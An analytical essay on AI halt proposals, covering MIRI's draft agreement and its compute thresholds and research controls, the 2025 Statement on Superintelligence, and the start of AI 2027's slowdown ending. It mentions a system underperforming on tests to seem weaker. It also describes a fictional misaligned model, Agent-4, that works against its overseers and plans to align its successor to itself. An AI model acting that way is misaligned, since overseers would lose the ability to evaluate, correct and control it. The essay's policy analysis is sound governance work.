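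For AI-assisted alignment research, this permission matters more than the 10^24 limit. New models trained under the limit would at first be worse than the best existing ones, so the researchers' best assistant would again be the best model that existed when the halt began. If negotiations took two years longer, researchers could have a far better assistant, along with any dangers it posed.

The limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training also allows a good deal of experimental work. Sixteen H100s would take over ten weeks to use that much compute. A team would not need the inspectors' approval to plant a flaw in an existing model for others to find if the training used less than 10^22 FLOP and the draft's separate research rules allowed the method. Developers could also use the allowance to make old models more capable, through the kind of reasoning training that OpenAI gave o1.

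The permission to run existing models depends on those models being fairly safe. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that running them would not obviously do much to advance superintelligence, and Barnett still treated existing systems as acceptable a year later. But Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes one that can substantially help build a dangerous successor. Since AI was reportedly already speeding up development inside AI companies in 2025, the permission is the part of the draft most likely to have gone out of date.

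If existing models did meet that definition, inspectors would have to check how people were using them. They would also have to track much smaller clusters, because a model that takes 10,000 chips or more to train can run on a few. One prohibited use they would look for is AI research, and alignment research looks very much like it from the outside.

### Why 10^24?

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher, and this is the main reason the limit is so low. Developers have formulas, called scaling laws, that predict how a model's errors in guessing text will fall as compute rises, but these don't show which error rate corresponds to being able to do research. The formulas also assume that methods and data stay the same, but both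 have changed.

MIRI calls the limit a gamble that 10^24 FLOP, with methods and data from before the agreement, is not enough to produce superintelligence. It compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake hard. This is a decent argument for a low limit, but it would support 10^23 or 10^25 FLOP nearly as well.

Existing models help explain why the team chose this number. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Both are over the limit, and MIRI considers neither dangerous in the relevant sense. MIRI is therefore knowingly proposing to forbid new models of a kind that has so far done no catastrophic harm, to leave a margin for better methods. Scher and colleagues kept the two training thresholds, the 16-chip rule and both models' compute figures in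 the version they published in the proceedings of a 2026 conference.

MIRI particularly wants to stop before AI can automate AI research. An automated researcher could offset hardware restrictions by finding more efficient training methods. It would also be much harder to supervise than a few thousand human specialists, whom inspectors can at least interview. MIRI's fuller case against stopping later depends on how hard alignment turns out to be.

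A higher threshold would be easier to enforce, because a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is far more conspicuous than one of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips, which would cost only about a million dollars. MIRI acknowledges this but gives it little weight.

Another objection was that governments would find the 10^24 FLOP threshold extreme. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, and California's law on frontier models starts at 10^26. MIRI's team agreed with the critic that political feasibility had probably shaped those figures, and said its own work focused on safety. The existing laws impose duties such as reporting, while the draft imposes a ban, so a government could accept 10^26 as the threshold for such duties and still think 10^24 too low for a ban. Limits below existing levels do have a precedent in the 1922 Washington Naval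 Treaty, which required the United States and other powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

### How a fixed limit loosens

Algorithmic progress loosens the Strict Threshold, as it does any fixed limit in FLOP. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, a run of F FLOP matches an older run of

F × g^t

FLOP made with methods t years older. Scher and colleagues use a factor of three. GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 20 times the Strict Threshold, so a legal run of 10^24 would match a run of that size after

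t = ln 20 / ln 3 ≈ 2.7 years.

To hold capability steady, officials would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year. It would fall to about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP after three years and to 10^22 after a little over four, an amount 16 unmonitored H100s can perform in a week. Lowering the limit further would achieve little unless inspectors could also find much smaller clusters. *Is a pause enforceable new paper out* raises the possibility that every such policy has a breakdown point, a size of training run too small to police. One critic of MIRI's thresholds thought superintelligence might be possible with only 10^20 FLOP, which would take 16 H100s under two hours.

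The factor of three may well be too low. It comes from a 2024 study of pre-training between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives that study's exact figure as 2.83. In December 2025 Scher published *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes improvements in post-training. Scher measured how fast the least compute used to reach each level of capability fell over time. The median was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold. Scher's best guess was 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true rate lay between 2 and 200.

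| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until 10^24 FLOP matches an older run of 2 × 10^25 | Time until 10^22 FLOP matches an older run of 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.7 years | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 1.3 years | 2.0 years |
| 20-fold | 1.0 year | 1.5 years |
| 60-fold | 0.7 years | 1.1 years |

A commenter objected that two unusually wasteful models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, drove Scher's result. Scher removed both and still got a median of 16-fold a year and an average of 44-fold. The commenter withdrew the claim but still distrusted the method, because its results for single capability levels ranged from almost no progress to more than 19,000-fold a year. That distrust seems justified. With so few models at each level, one odd data point can produce a nonsensical result, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that careless use of a similar method could suggest an improvement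 of over 200 million-fold a year. But the commenter agreed that threefold a year was too low for this kind of progress.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with a likely range of 2 to 50, and argues that much of the gain probably comes from better training data rather than improved algorithms.

Scher measured how quickly followers catch up with a capability that already exists. That is the right rate for estimating when a legal training run will match today's best models, but it may be too high for estimating when one could produce a superintelligence, since nobody has built one to copy. Followers also benefit from training on the outputs of stronger models. During a halt, they could still train on the outputs of existing models, but no stronger models would appear.

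A cap on compute might itself slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the gains from 2017 to 2023 to two changes that help more as training runs get larger: the switch to a network design called the transformer, and a better balance between model size and amount of data. Bengio and colleagues say compute for the largest models has been growing about fivefold a year. The draft would stop that growth, and some of the measured progress might stop with it. But the evidence is thin. Epoch AI points out that the paper's experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, so applying their results to runs of 10^23 means extrapolating across five orders of magnitude.

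Much of the drift could happen before the agreement takes effect, which MIRI assumes would be one or two years after the draft. If progress is threefold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would by then be equivalent to one using 3 to 9 times as much compute at the time of the draft. At Scher's later best guess, it would be equivalent to one using 20 to 400 times as much, and negotiators who wanted to keep the original margin would have to set a much lower threshold.

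The draft lets officials change the limit. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can change it immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. Lowering the limit repeatedly, as Yudkowsky's article proposes, would therefore need American and Chinese consent each time. Scher and colleagues also propose restricting research into better training methods, because they do not expect a compute limit to work for long otherwise.

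### Reasoning after training

The thresholds count only training FLOP, not inference, so a developer who cannot train a bigger model can still let an existing one reason for longer. Scher and colleagues acknowledged that OpenAI's reasoning models may be an early sign that capability depends less on large training runs than the draft assumes, but they thought the agreement would probably still be sufficient if governments adopted it soon.

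How much this matters depends partly on what inference costs. In the discussion of *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, Scher argued that the cost is usually too low to restrain anyone dangerous, and cited a study in which AI produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. The commenter replied that cost does matter for the hardest tasks today's models can do. The commenter's view is more reassuring for inspectors because, as Barnett notes, if dangerous results take an enormous amount of inference, people may be able to get them only on large clusters that are already monitored. Inspectors would then have to examine what the models on those clusters were working on, whereas the draft mainly asks them to rule out training.

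## Restricting research as well as training: MIRI's draft agreement

A limit on training compute restrains AI capabilities less as training methods improve, so the draft also restricts research into better methods. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but think it is necessary here.

Scher and colleagues worry partly about gradual progress. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, inspectors have to watch ever smaller clusters, until ordinary home computers become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. Another jump like that might give inspectors little warning. Somebody might also find a way of building AI that needs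 far less compute than training large neural networks. People learn from much less data than today's models do, which suggests that more efficient methods exist.

Monitoring chips will not stop this research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that around half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were developed with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. The draft lets anyone own up to 16 H100s without monitoring. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a serious project would eventually need a bigger, more visible cluster. But much of the early work could be done on unmonitored hardware, so the restrictions have to apply to people as well as chips.

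### What the draft restricts

Article VIII restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or undermine verification. It lists four kinds:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise capability towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the compute needed;
- methods for training across scattered sites that would let someone build superintelligence outside monitored facilities, or methods designed to evade the training limits;
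- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, remains free if it doesn't advance general cognitive abilities.

The article's scope depends heavily on the words "significantly" and "dramatically". In their notes, Scher and colleagues describe a wider ban, on any research that could make training cheaper or AI more capable. A method that saved 2% of training compute would fall under that description but probably not under the article. The notes are closer to the earlier text on the book's website, If Anyone Builds It's *Article VIII*, which covered any improvement to frontier methods that raised capability or efficiency, along with all research into AI paradigms beyond machine learning. The November draft is narrower, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026), from May, still presents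 it as MIRI's example of an agreement.

The Research Controls division of the Coalition Technical Body decides which research is restricted. Each member country sends a representative to the division. It classifies this research as either Controlled, which may continue under monitoring, or Banned, but the draft gives no criteria for choosing between them. Countries may not fund, host, teach or publish Banned Research, or supply tools for it. These prohibitions are meant to cover cases such as a company in one country hiring somebody in a second to operate chips in a third.

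The ban on publishing could face legal challenges in American courts. Scher and colleagues cite the law that makes nuclear weapons information secret from the moment anyone creates it. Whether that law is constitutional remains unresolved, because in 1979 the government dropped the case that might have settled the question.

The list of restricted research can grow. Scher and colleagues mention brain-inspired AI and consumer hardware that trains models efficiently as possible additions. The head of the technical body can extend the restrictions immediately, using the same emergency procedure as for the training limits. Article VIII has no grace period, so a researcher's legal project could become restricted the next day.

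### Keeping track of researchers

Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research. They counted 2,708 contributors named in the papers and announcements for six leading model families, then raised their estimate to about 5,000 to allow for companies that publish no such list. Perhaps only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development. A broader definition gives much larger figures, such as the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences.

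Under Article IX, each government would have an agency that stays in contact with researchers whose work is close to restricted research and penalises those who do restricted work. The agency would also take reports from anyone who accidentally made a restricted discovery. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted work, track where they were employed, and place auditors in former AI labs. There is also a precedent for offering incentives, as several governments set up a centre in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists employed on peaceful projects.

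The list of approved training techniques provides another check. If inspectors find an unfamiliar technique in a declared training run, somebody has probably been doing restricted research. The draft also protects whistleblowers by offering asylum to them and their families and canceling any contract that would keep them quiet.

Inspecting a suspected secret site is harder because the Executive Council must agree unanimously. As written, the draft would apparently allow the United States or China to block an inspection of its own laboratories.

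Scher later catalogued 28 ways of checking on research, including lie detectors and sting operations. Scher thought whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work looked best for finding secret projects, and favoured automated review of declared organisations' code and of what they use their models for. Scher guesses informally that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, as law-abiding people and investors left the field.

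These methods work much better on humans than on AI systems. A secret project that uses AI systems as researchers needs computing power but hardly any staff, so few people could be interviewed or inform on it. Scher expects AI to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. The small number of human experts would then be much less reassuring than it was in the November draft.

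### Which alignment work could continue

Article VIII doesn't mention alignment research. Scher and colleagues clearly want it to continue, since they sketch a later stage in which the world directs its resources towards alignment and other problems, but they don't say which kinds of work would be allowed. Most verdicts below are therefore inferences from the draft's wording, and the Research Controls division could decide differently.

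| Alignment work | Verdict | Deciding words in the draft | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a model's internals | Free | The draft "restricts only research that would materially advance toward ASI" or undermine verification | Inference |
| Testing models for deception | Free | Frontier methods exclude those that "do not change the parameters of a trained model" | Inference |
| New training methods meant to instil goals, up to 10^22 FLOP | Unclear | "would significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance" | Inference |
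| The same methods, above 10^22 FLOP | Banned until the technical body approves the method | "may only employ techniques on this Whitelist" | Stated |
| Training small models with deliberate flaws | Free up to 10^22 FLOP; needs approval above | "without oversight or approval from the CTB" (the technical body) | Limits stated; inference that Article VIII doesn't apply |
| Having an existing model run such experiments | Unclear | Chips must not serve "prohibited activities, such as large-scale AI training" | Inference |

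Reading a model's internals is the safest of these. It usually leaves the model unchanged, although researchers sometimes train a second, smaller network to interpret the first, and that would count as a training run. Learning how a model stores knowledge might also show somebody how to train one more efficiently. The division could then restrict further work of that kind, but it would probably learn of the discovery only after it was made.

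Tests for deception have a similar problem. A tester who suspects a model is hiding an ability will look for ways to draw it out. Scher and colleagues want the technical body to watch for new prompting methods that make an old model perform much better, and their notes list advances in inference among those a ban would need to cover. So a very successful test might be restricted. The definition quoted in the table suggests otherwise, but it is weak evidence because it defines a phrase that Article VIII no longer uses.

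Most experiments that train deliberate flaws into models fit under the lower limit. By the rule of thumb F ≈ 6 × N × D, 10^22 FLOP is enough to train even Llama 3.1 405B on about 4 billion further tokens, which is plenty for most of these experiments. In larger experiments, the technical body can pause a monitored run that shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", and a model trained to deceive people will show such behavior if the experiment works. Inspectors would presumably make allowances, but the draft doesn't require them to.

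New training methods are in a worse position because they can't already be on the approved list. A team would have to test a new method on small runs and then ask the technical body to add it. For a good method, this might only mean a delay. But some methods may show their value only in large runs, which the team couldn't do until the body had approved the method.

No clause forbids using an existing model as a research assistant, and an experiment that is legal for a person to run is presumably legal for a model. The restrictions on research are hard to enforce on models, because a model writes training code and runs experiments whether it is making another model more honest or more capable. Scher's suggestions include letting chips run only approved models, possibly after developers have trained those models to refuse AI research or removed the relevant knowledge. For new models, Scher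 suggests limiting code to 5% of the training data and setting a maximum score on tests of AI research ability. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) also raises the idea of making existing models worse at helping with dangerous AI development.

An assistant that can't write training code or do well on AI research tests is not much use for running alignment experiments. The draft seems to permit AI-assisted alignment research, but enforcing the agreement in these ways could remove most of the assistance. Scher acknowledges that refusal training and similar techniques are not yet robust, so for now they might hinder honest researchers more than people determined to get around them.

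### When one method improves both alignment and capability

Suppose a team trains a model to notice and admit its own mistakes. The model becomes more honest, but it also gets better at mathematics because it catches its errors. Under Article VIII, whether the work is restricted depends on how much the method would raise capability, regardless of why the team developed it. If the gain in mathematics is a sign of a large general improvement, the work is restricted.

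Scher and colleagues do not discuss such a case. It seems to fit best in the Controlled category, since the team could continue under monitoring. Scher's later paper adds two procedures that would help. Researchers would register their plans in advance, and officials would review results before publication. But Scher notes that predicting the effects of research is inherently difficult, and the paper leaves open what an agreement should restrict.

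One commenter on the draft suggested tests for drawing the line, such as requiring researchers to name the specific task they were trying to solve or banning any system that still worked well when copied into another field. A member of MIRI's team called the ideas a reasonable first pass and admitted having no good answers yet about the details of Article VIII.

Tests like these would impede alignment research. A method for making AI systems honest is valuable largely because it works on many systems and tasks, so it would fail a test designed to catch general methods. The commenter also worried that officials would face heavy pressure to restrict less. That seems right, and companies would have a strong incentive to describe capability work as safety work. Officials who resisted this pressure by refusing all doubtful cases would block much real alignment research.

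Plan A, a rival proposal, would set no fixed boundary. *total research transparency would be nice* describes it as letting the parties see all of one another's AI research and then negotiate over anything they disliked. They could judge a method by its results, but by then everyone would have seen how it worked.

### What would end the halt

The agreement has unlimited duration, and none of its articles sets a condition for ending it. Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions in the accompanying paper but leave the details open:

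- a strong alignment field that has been solving alignment problems successfully for years;
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work;
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI;
- a globally monitored project that develops AI with due caution.

Leaders might also want solutions to problems such as unemployment and concentrated power. In practice, the restrictions would end when the United States and China agreed to lift them. The Executive Council would hold a review conference every three years.

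Scher and colleagues expect all this to take "potentially decades". They think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Barnett and Scher had written earlier that a halt should last as long as necessary, even centuries. They also wrote that the field lacked even a theoretical roadmap for confidently solving the known safety problems.

The permitted work could probably produce years of successful results. Researchers would have existing models to study and plenty of time. The halt would put thousands of skilled AI developers out of their jobs, and governments could pay them to work on alignment. Some people would stay away for fear of breaking a vaguely worded criminal law, but the field could still end up much larger than before.

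It is less clear what such a record would prove. Scher and colleagues themselves expect far tougher alignment problems to appear only in more advanced systems. Researchers could spend twenty years fixing every fault they found in the old models and never encounter the faults that matter most. Belrose's point about feedback therefore applies here as much as to PauseAI's halt.

Restricting research also makes the consensus harder to reach, because experts would have to agree that a method works on superintelligence when nobody had tried it on anything close. A good enough theory might persuade them, or a reliable way to read a model's goals from its weights. MIRI doubts that early AI systems will solve the problem, although Barnett and Scher accept that future systems could help if people had strong reasons to trust them. They also suggest looking for alternatives, such as enhancing human intelligence.

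Someone sympathetic to the draft argued that the governing body could relax the rules once researchers produced credible arguments for safety. A supporter of a later stop replied that the draft slows practical safety research and so lacks a good way to end the restrictions. The governing body does have the power to relax them, but researchers would still need evidence for their arguments.

The monitored joint project is probably the best answer. Scher and colleagues list it as a condition for lifting the restrictions, but it makes more sense as a way of meeting the other conditions. A single closely guarded project could train slightly stronger models, check whether existing alignment methods still worked on them, and stop if they didn't. The draft's exceptions procedure could allow training runs above the limit, and the Research Controls division could classify the research as Controlled.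 Barnett and Scher ask what conditions would make such an exception safe but don't answer. The project would also require the United States and China to agree to build more capable AI before they had the consensus that was supposed to come first.

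## Prohibiting an outcome: the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, released on 22 October 2025, draws its halt line at an outcome, superintelligence. It has no FLOP limit, reference model or inspectors. Tens of thousands of people had already backed this call for a prohibition when, a few weeks later, Scher and colleagues released a draft agreement as an example of how to carry it out.

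### The sentence and its signatories

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would last at least until superintelligence has "strong public buy-in" and there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it "safely and controllably". Governments could keep the prohibition even after both conditions are met.

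The preamble defines superintelligence as AI that far outperforms all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's launch press release, reposted by Hardin (2026) in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, uses a lower threshold, "most cognitive tasks". A system that outperformed everyone at science, programming and persuasion but had poor long-term memory might meet the press release's definition but not the preamble's.

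The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* reports over 15,000 signatures on release day and almost 65,000 by the end of the month. By June 2026, the institute's list of open letters showed 134,015. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, eight Nobel laureates, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, Prince Harry, the Republican Steve Bannon and the Democrat Susan Rice. Some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed, as did the chief executive of the Chinese AI company Zhipu.

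The statement's wording is broad enough to fit different plans, as the positions of two less famous signatories show. Nate Soares of MIRI signed, although he would have written a different statement. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, also signed, and called it basically common sense and not a detailed policy. MIRI wants to stop AI development before AI can automate AI research. Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, has since proposed Plan A, under which governments would first raise AI to about the level of the best human experts. Neither plan permits superintelligence in the meantime, so both are consistent with the statement. But alignment researchers would work with today's models under MIRI's plan, while under Plan A they could work with AI about as capable as the best human researchers.

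### The poll

The institute published a poll alongside the statement. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", meaning systems that perform well beyond the best humans on virtually all cognitive tasks. They also read that many AI researchers expect that the step from expert-level to superhuman AI may take only months or weeks.

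About 34% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, and another 30% said that nobody should ever develop it, for a total of 64%. Only the first answer resembles the statement's own position, though people who chose "never" would presumably still prefer a conditional ban to none.

The other headline figure, the 5% who wanted development "as quickly as possible", is less solid. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) treats this as support for the status quo, and the institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. But respondents could also choose development through normal business processes, which arguably describes the status quo better. About 16% chose one of these two options.

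In a separate question, 64% of respondents supported an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe. They could back several approaches, and both heavy regulation (73%) and "regulation like software" got more support than the pause.

The poll answers most relevant to AI-assisted alignment research concern expert-level AI. The pollster's description of it includes carrying out original research projects from start to finish without human guidance, which is roughly what an automated alignment researcher would do. Under current conditions, 57% of respondents opposed building such AI (17% said never, 40% said not until it is proven safe). The statement doesn't require public support for expert-level AI, but a government that took the poll seriously would have trouble using it to justify a plan to build expert-level AI first.

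### What counts as development

On a narrow reading, the prohibition covers only superintelligence itself and whatever would directly produce it. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger thezvi, who signed the statement, interprets it as forbidding any action with a substantial chance of being the "proximate cause" of superintelligence. Under this reading, companies could keep building ordinary AI. They could presumably also build a system equal to the best human alignment researchers and run many copies of it on alignment for as long as it took.

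On a broad reading, "development" includes the steps towards superintelligence, just as developing a drug includes years of laboratory work before the drug exists. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) reported the statement this way, as a call to ban research that could lead to superintelligence. Automated AI research is the most obvious such step, and a ban on it could easily prohibit AI-assisted alignment research too, as with MIRI's research restrictions.

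The signatories' comments don't settle how broadly to read the prohibition. Stuart Russell described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Bengio spoke of advancing safely towards superintelligence, which suggests that a good deal of research would continue. Others, such as the actor Stephen Fry and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, think superintelligence is unnecessary. Moore wants AI tools that cure diseases and solve practical problems. A general-purpose AI system that does research is hard to describe as that kind of tool, so some signatories might well object to it even though the narrow reading allows it.

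Tegmark says the vagueness was deliberate. He compares the statement to early demands for a ban on child labour, which people could support before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". In his view, the signatures would create political will, and experts would then write the law. This is a reasonable way to start a campaign, but the 134,015 signatures are not evidence of support for drawing the line in any particular place.

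The organisers have since become more specific. The Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, issued in March 2026 by a coalition they had convened, repeats the prohibition and adds that nobody should design AI systems to "autonomously self-improve". In September Anthony Aguirre, the institute's chief executive, asked every country to halt the development of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems (Aguirre 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). Four days later the institute's policy director made a somewhat weaker request, that countries press companies to limit the practice until "the research to make it safe has been done" (Brakel 2026, *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*).

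So the organisers now want much of what the broad reading would provide. But they list it as a separate demand, which suggests they didn't think the 2025 sentence clearly covered it. It seems to me that the narrow reading fits the wording better, though the broad reading is a better guide to what the institute would support today.

Neither Aguirre nor Brakel explains what would happen to AI-assisted alignment research. A model that invents a training method to make its successor more honest is arguably doing recursive self-improvement. Aguirre's halt would probably stop this work, but Brakel's limit might not. Someone has to do the research that makes self-improvement safe.

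### Seeing the line in advance

Even if everyone agreed on the narrow reading, inspectors would need to know when a developer was about to cross the line. They can't test a superintelligence before it exists, and no exam covers essentially all cognitive tasks. Tegmark cites a definition of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at all kinds of cognitive tasks) that he helped write. By that definition, GPT-4 was 27% of the way there and its successor GPT-5 was 57%. Such scores can track progress towards human level, but the halt line is an unknown distance past 100%. Human examiners may also struggle to grade answers that are better than their own, and a system could answer badly on purpose to appear weaker.

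A system could also be dangerous without being superintelligent. The prohibition would not cover a system that far surpassed people at hacking and AI research but was mediocre at much else.

Speed makes this worse. Suppose inspectors test a company's best system every T months, and AI help makes the company's algorithmic progress m times faster than it would otherwise be. (This m is called the AI R&D progress multiplier.) Between two tests, the company makes

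m × T

months of progress at the unaided pace. With a multiplier of 10 and a test every three months, that is 30 months' worth. If the last system to pass was G months of unaided progress short of superintelligence, the inspectors will catch the next one in time only if

T < G / m.

For a gap of 12 months and a multiplier of 10, they would have to test about every five weeks. The multiplier would probably also rise as the systems improved. If it started at 5 and doubled every month, three months would bring

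5 × (2³ − 1) / ln 2 ≈ 50 months

of progress, compared with 15 at a constant multiplier. These numbers are only illustrations, and the real difficulty is that nobody knows G.

Scher and colleagues think that once AI automates AI research, substantially superhuman AI could follow within months or a few years. Frequent testing might keep up if the transition takes a few years, but it is much less likely to if the transition takes months, particularly if each round of tests takes several weeks.

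Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, doubts that there will be a runaway process at all. In a November 2025 debate with Tegmark, transcribed in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, Ball pointed out that people used iron to make better iron and computers to design better computers, and neither led to an explosion. Tegmark replied that humans took part in those loops and so limited their speed, whereas AI systems might eventually need no humans. That seems right, but it doesn't show how fast such a loop would run, since researchers, human or AI, must still wait for experiments to finish.

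An enforceable prohibition therefore needs a second line before the outcome, such as a compute limit, a test score or the first AI system that can run a laboratory's research unaided. Ball predicted that, with GPT-5 as the current model, regulators would allow GPT-6 but ban GPT-7 as too scary. That would repeat the 2023 letter's method with a limit two generations higher.

### Could anyone enforce it?

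Ball's main objection is that a legal ban would have to define superintelligence. He imagined a system that solves the outstanding problems of mathematics, writes code and reasons about law better than anyone, and speeds up AI research, all without threatening anybody. A definition broad enough to cover the dangerous systems might also ban this one.

Tegmark answered that the law needn't mention superintelligence. Governments could treat AI like medicines or nuclear reactors and require developers to show independent experts that their systems are safe, with stricter standards for riskier systems. Before building a reactor, he said, a company must show that it expects less than one meltdown in 10,000 years. He thinks nobody could yet make a comparable case for superintelligence, so it would stay forbidden without anyone having to define it.

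This is a good answer to the problem of definition, but it moves the halt line from superintelligence to any system, at any level, whose developer can't make a convincing safety case. That is close to what PauseAI wants. Ball noticed that Tegmark had spent little of the debate defending the prohibition itself. He also doubted that anyone knew what to certify. Aviation regulators check turbine blades and company procedures against detailed standards, but there are no such standards for a general AI system. Ball thought a licensing body would also come under pressure to reject useful systems because they threatened jobs.

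The timing of the developer's case also matters. Tegmark often spoke of approval before launch, as with drugs, but a superintelligence could do damage inside the company before anyone applied to launch it. Nuclear reactors are the better model because they need approval before construction. Aguirre now asks for licensing before development and again before release.

International enforcement is harder still. Ball doubts that governments would cooperate, and fears that if they did, the one group permitted to study superintelligence would become a global monopoly. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* calls the ban "laughable" because investors want returns, armed forces want an advantage and no Western leader will risk falling behind. Tegmark thinks the Chinese leadership would never let a company build something capable of overthrowing it, and expects American security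 officials to reach the same view. His evidence includes a second-hand story from Elon Musk about a meeting in China, which is weak support for a treaty. By September 2026, Aguirre's institute had reported that 22 countries had declared that AI must stay under human control, but also that President Trump had rejected any international scheme to govern it.

thezvi objects that Ball offers only two choices, a global authority with unchecked power or superintelligence as soon as somebody can build it, and that opposing the second doesn't commit anyone to the first. The writer Scott Alexander made a related point, that people can establish that they share a goal before they work out a plan. Both replies defend signing the statement. Neither shows that a prohibition would work.

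### Who decides that it is safe

The institute didn't name a body to judge whether a consensus exists. "Broad" implies that a few dissenters couldn't block it, but the result would depend on who was asked. Tegmark wants experts with no money at stake, which would exclude many of the people who know the most about frontier systems. Experts may also agree for bad reasons. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* notes that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, considered large language models overrated and headed for a dead end. Someone who believes that may call the next model safe because they expect it to work poorly, which isn't evidence that anyone could control it if it worked well.

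The 2025 statement requires consensus that superintelligence "will be done" safely, so experts would have to trust the builders as well as the method. The 2026 declaration changed the wording to "can be done", which one laboratory with a sound method might satisfy even if its competitors ignored that method.

Public buy-in is easier to measure, but no one has said which public's support is needed or what level counts as strong. A commenter on thezvi's post asked whether any technology, from the printing press to the car, had ever met both conditions. Probably few met them in advance, though supporters can fairly reply that few of those technologies could have killed everyone.

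Ball said he would have kept quiet about a statement that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He objected to the "until proven safe" part because he couldn't see how the safety research would proceed. Like Belrose, he thinks this research needs the stronger systems themselves, or at least large parts of them in a constrained setting. Tegmark's comparison with medicines somewhat supports Ball. Drug companies first test a new drug on a few people, and a failed trial harms only them. But Tegmark argues that with superintelligence one mistake is too many, so there may be no equivalent of a small trial.

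Researchers can learn something about controlling superintelligence without building it. Tegmark and three students calculated how often humans would lose control under a popular scheme in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones, step by step. In their most optimistic scenario, control failed 92% of the time. A calculation like this can cast doubt on a scheme, but it would be much harder to approve one this way, because the calculation can leave out whatever would go wrong. Bengio hopes for systems that are by design incapable of harming people. If somebody found such a design and could explain why it worked, experts might agree that it was safe with less testing.

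Otherwise, the chance of a consensus depends a lot on how the prohibition is read. If governments ban only the finished system, researchers could test their methods on AI as good as the best human experts, with that AI's help, but would still have to extrapolate from it to superintelligence. If governments also ban automated AI research, researchers would have to extrapolate further, with less help from AI. The narrow reading therefore makes the first condition for lifting the ban more likely to be met, but it also lets companies work right up to the threshold of superintelligence, which nobody can locate.

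## Stopping on evidence of misalignment: the AI 2027 slowdown ending

A developer that can't locate the threshold of superintelligence might keep going until it finds evidence that its own systems are misaligned. This is roughly what happens in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, which its authors call a forecast and not a recommendation. They first wrote an ending in which the company races on and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. Then they returned to the same decision and wrote the path they thought most likely to keep humans in control. They think slowing down is better than racing, but they don't endorse many other choices in the story. In 2026 they recommended a different approach, Plan A.

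### How the company comes to stop

By September 2027, the fictional American company OpenBrain has automated its research. A single copy of its newest model, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human even at human speed, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times that speed. Algorithmic progress is only about 50 times faster as a result, because there isn't enough computing power for all the experiments. That is still about a year's progress every week, and the company's human staff can barely follow. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind.

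Agent-4 is misaligned. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and reliably rewarded honesty only where someone could check it. OpenBrain lets it handle the company's cybersecurity and design the next model, Agent-5, which Agent-4 plans to align to itself. Several signs then appear that Agent-4 is working against its overseers, but none is conclusive.

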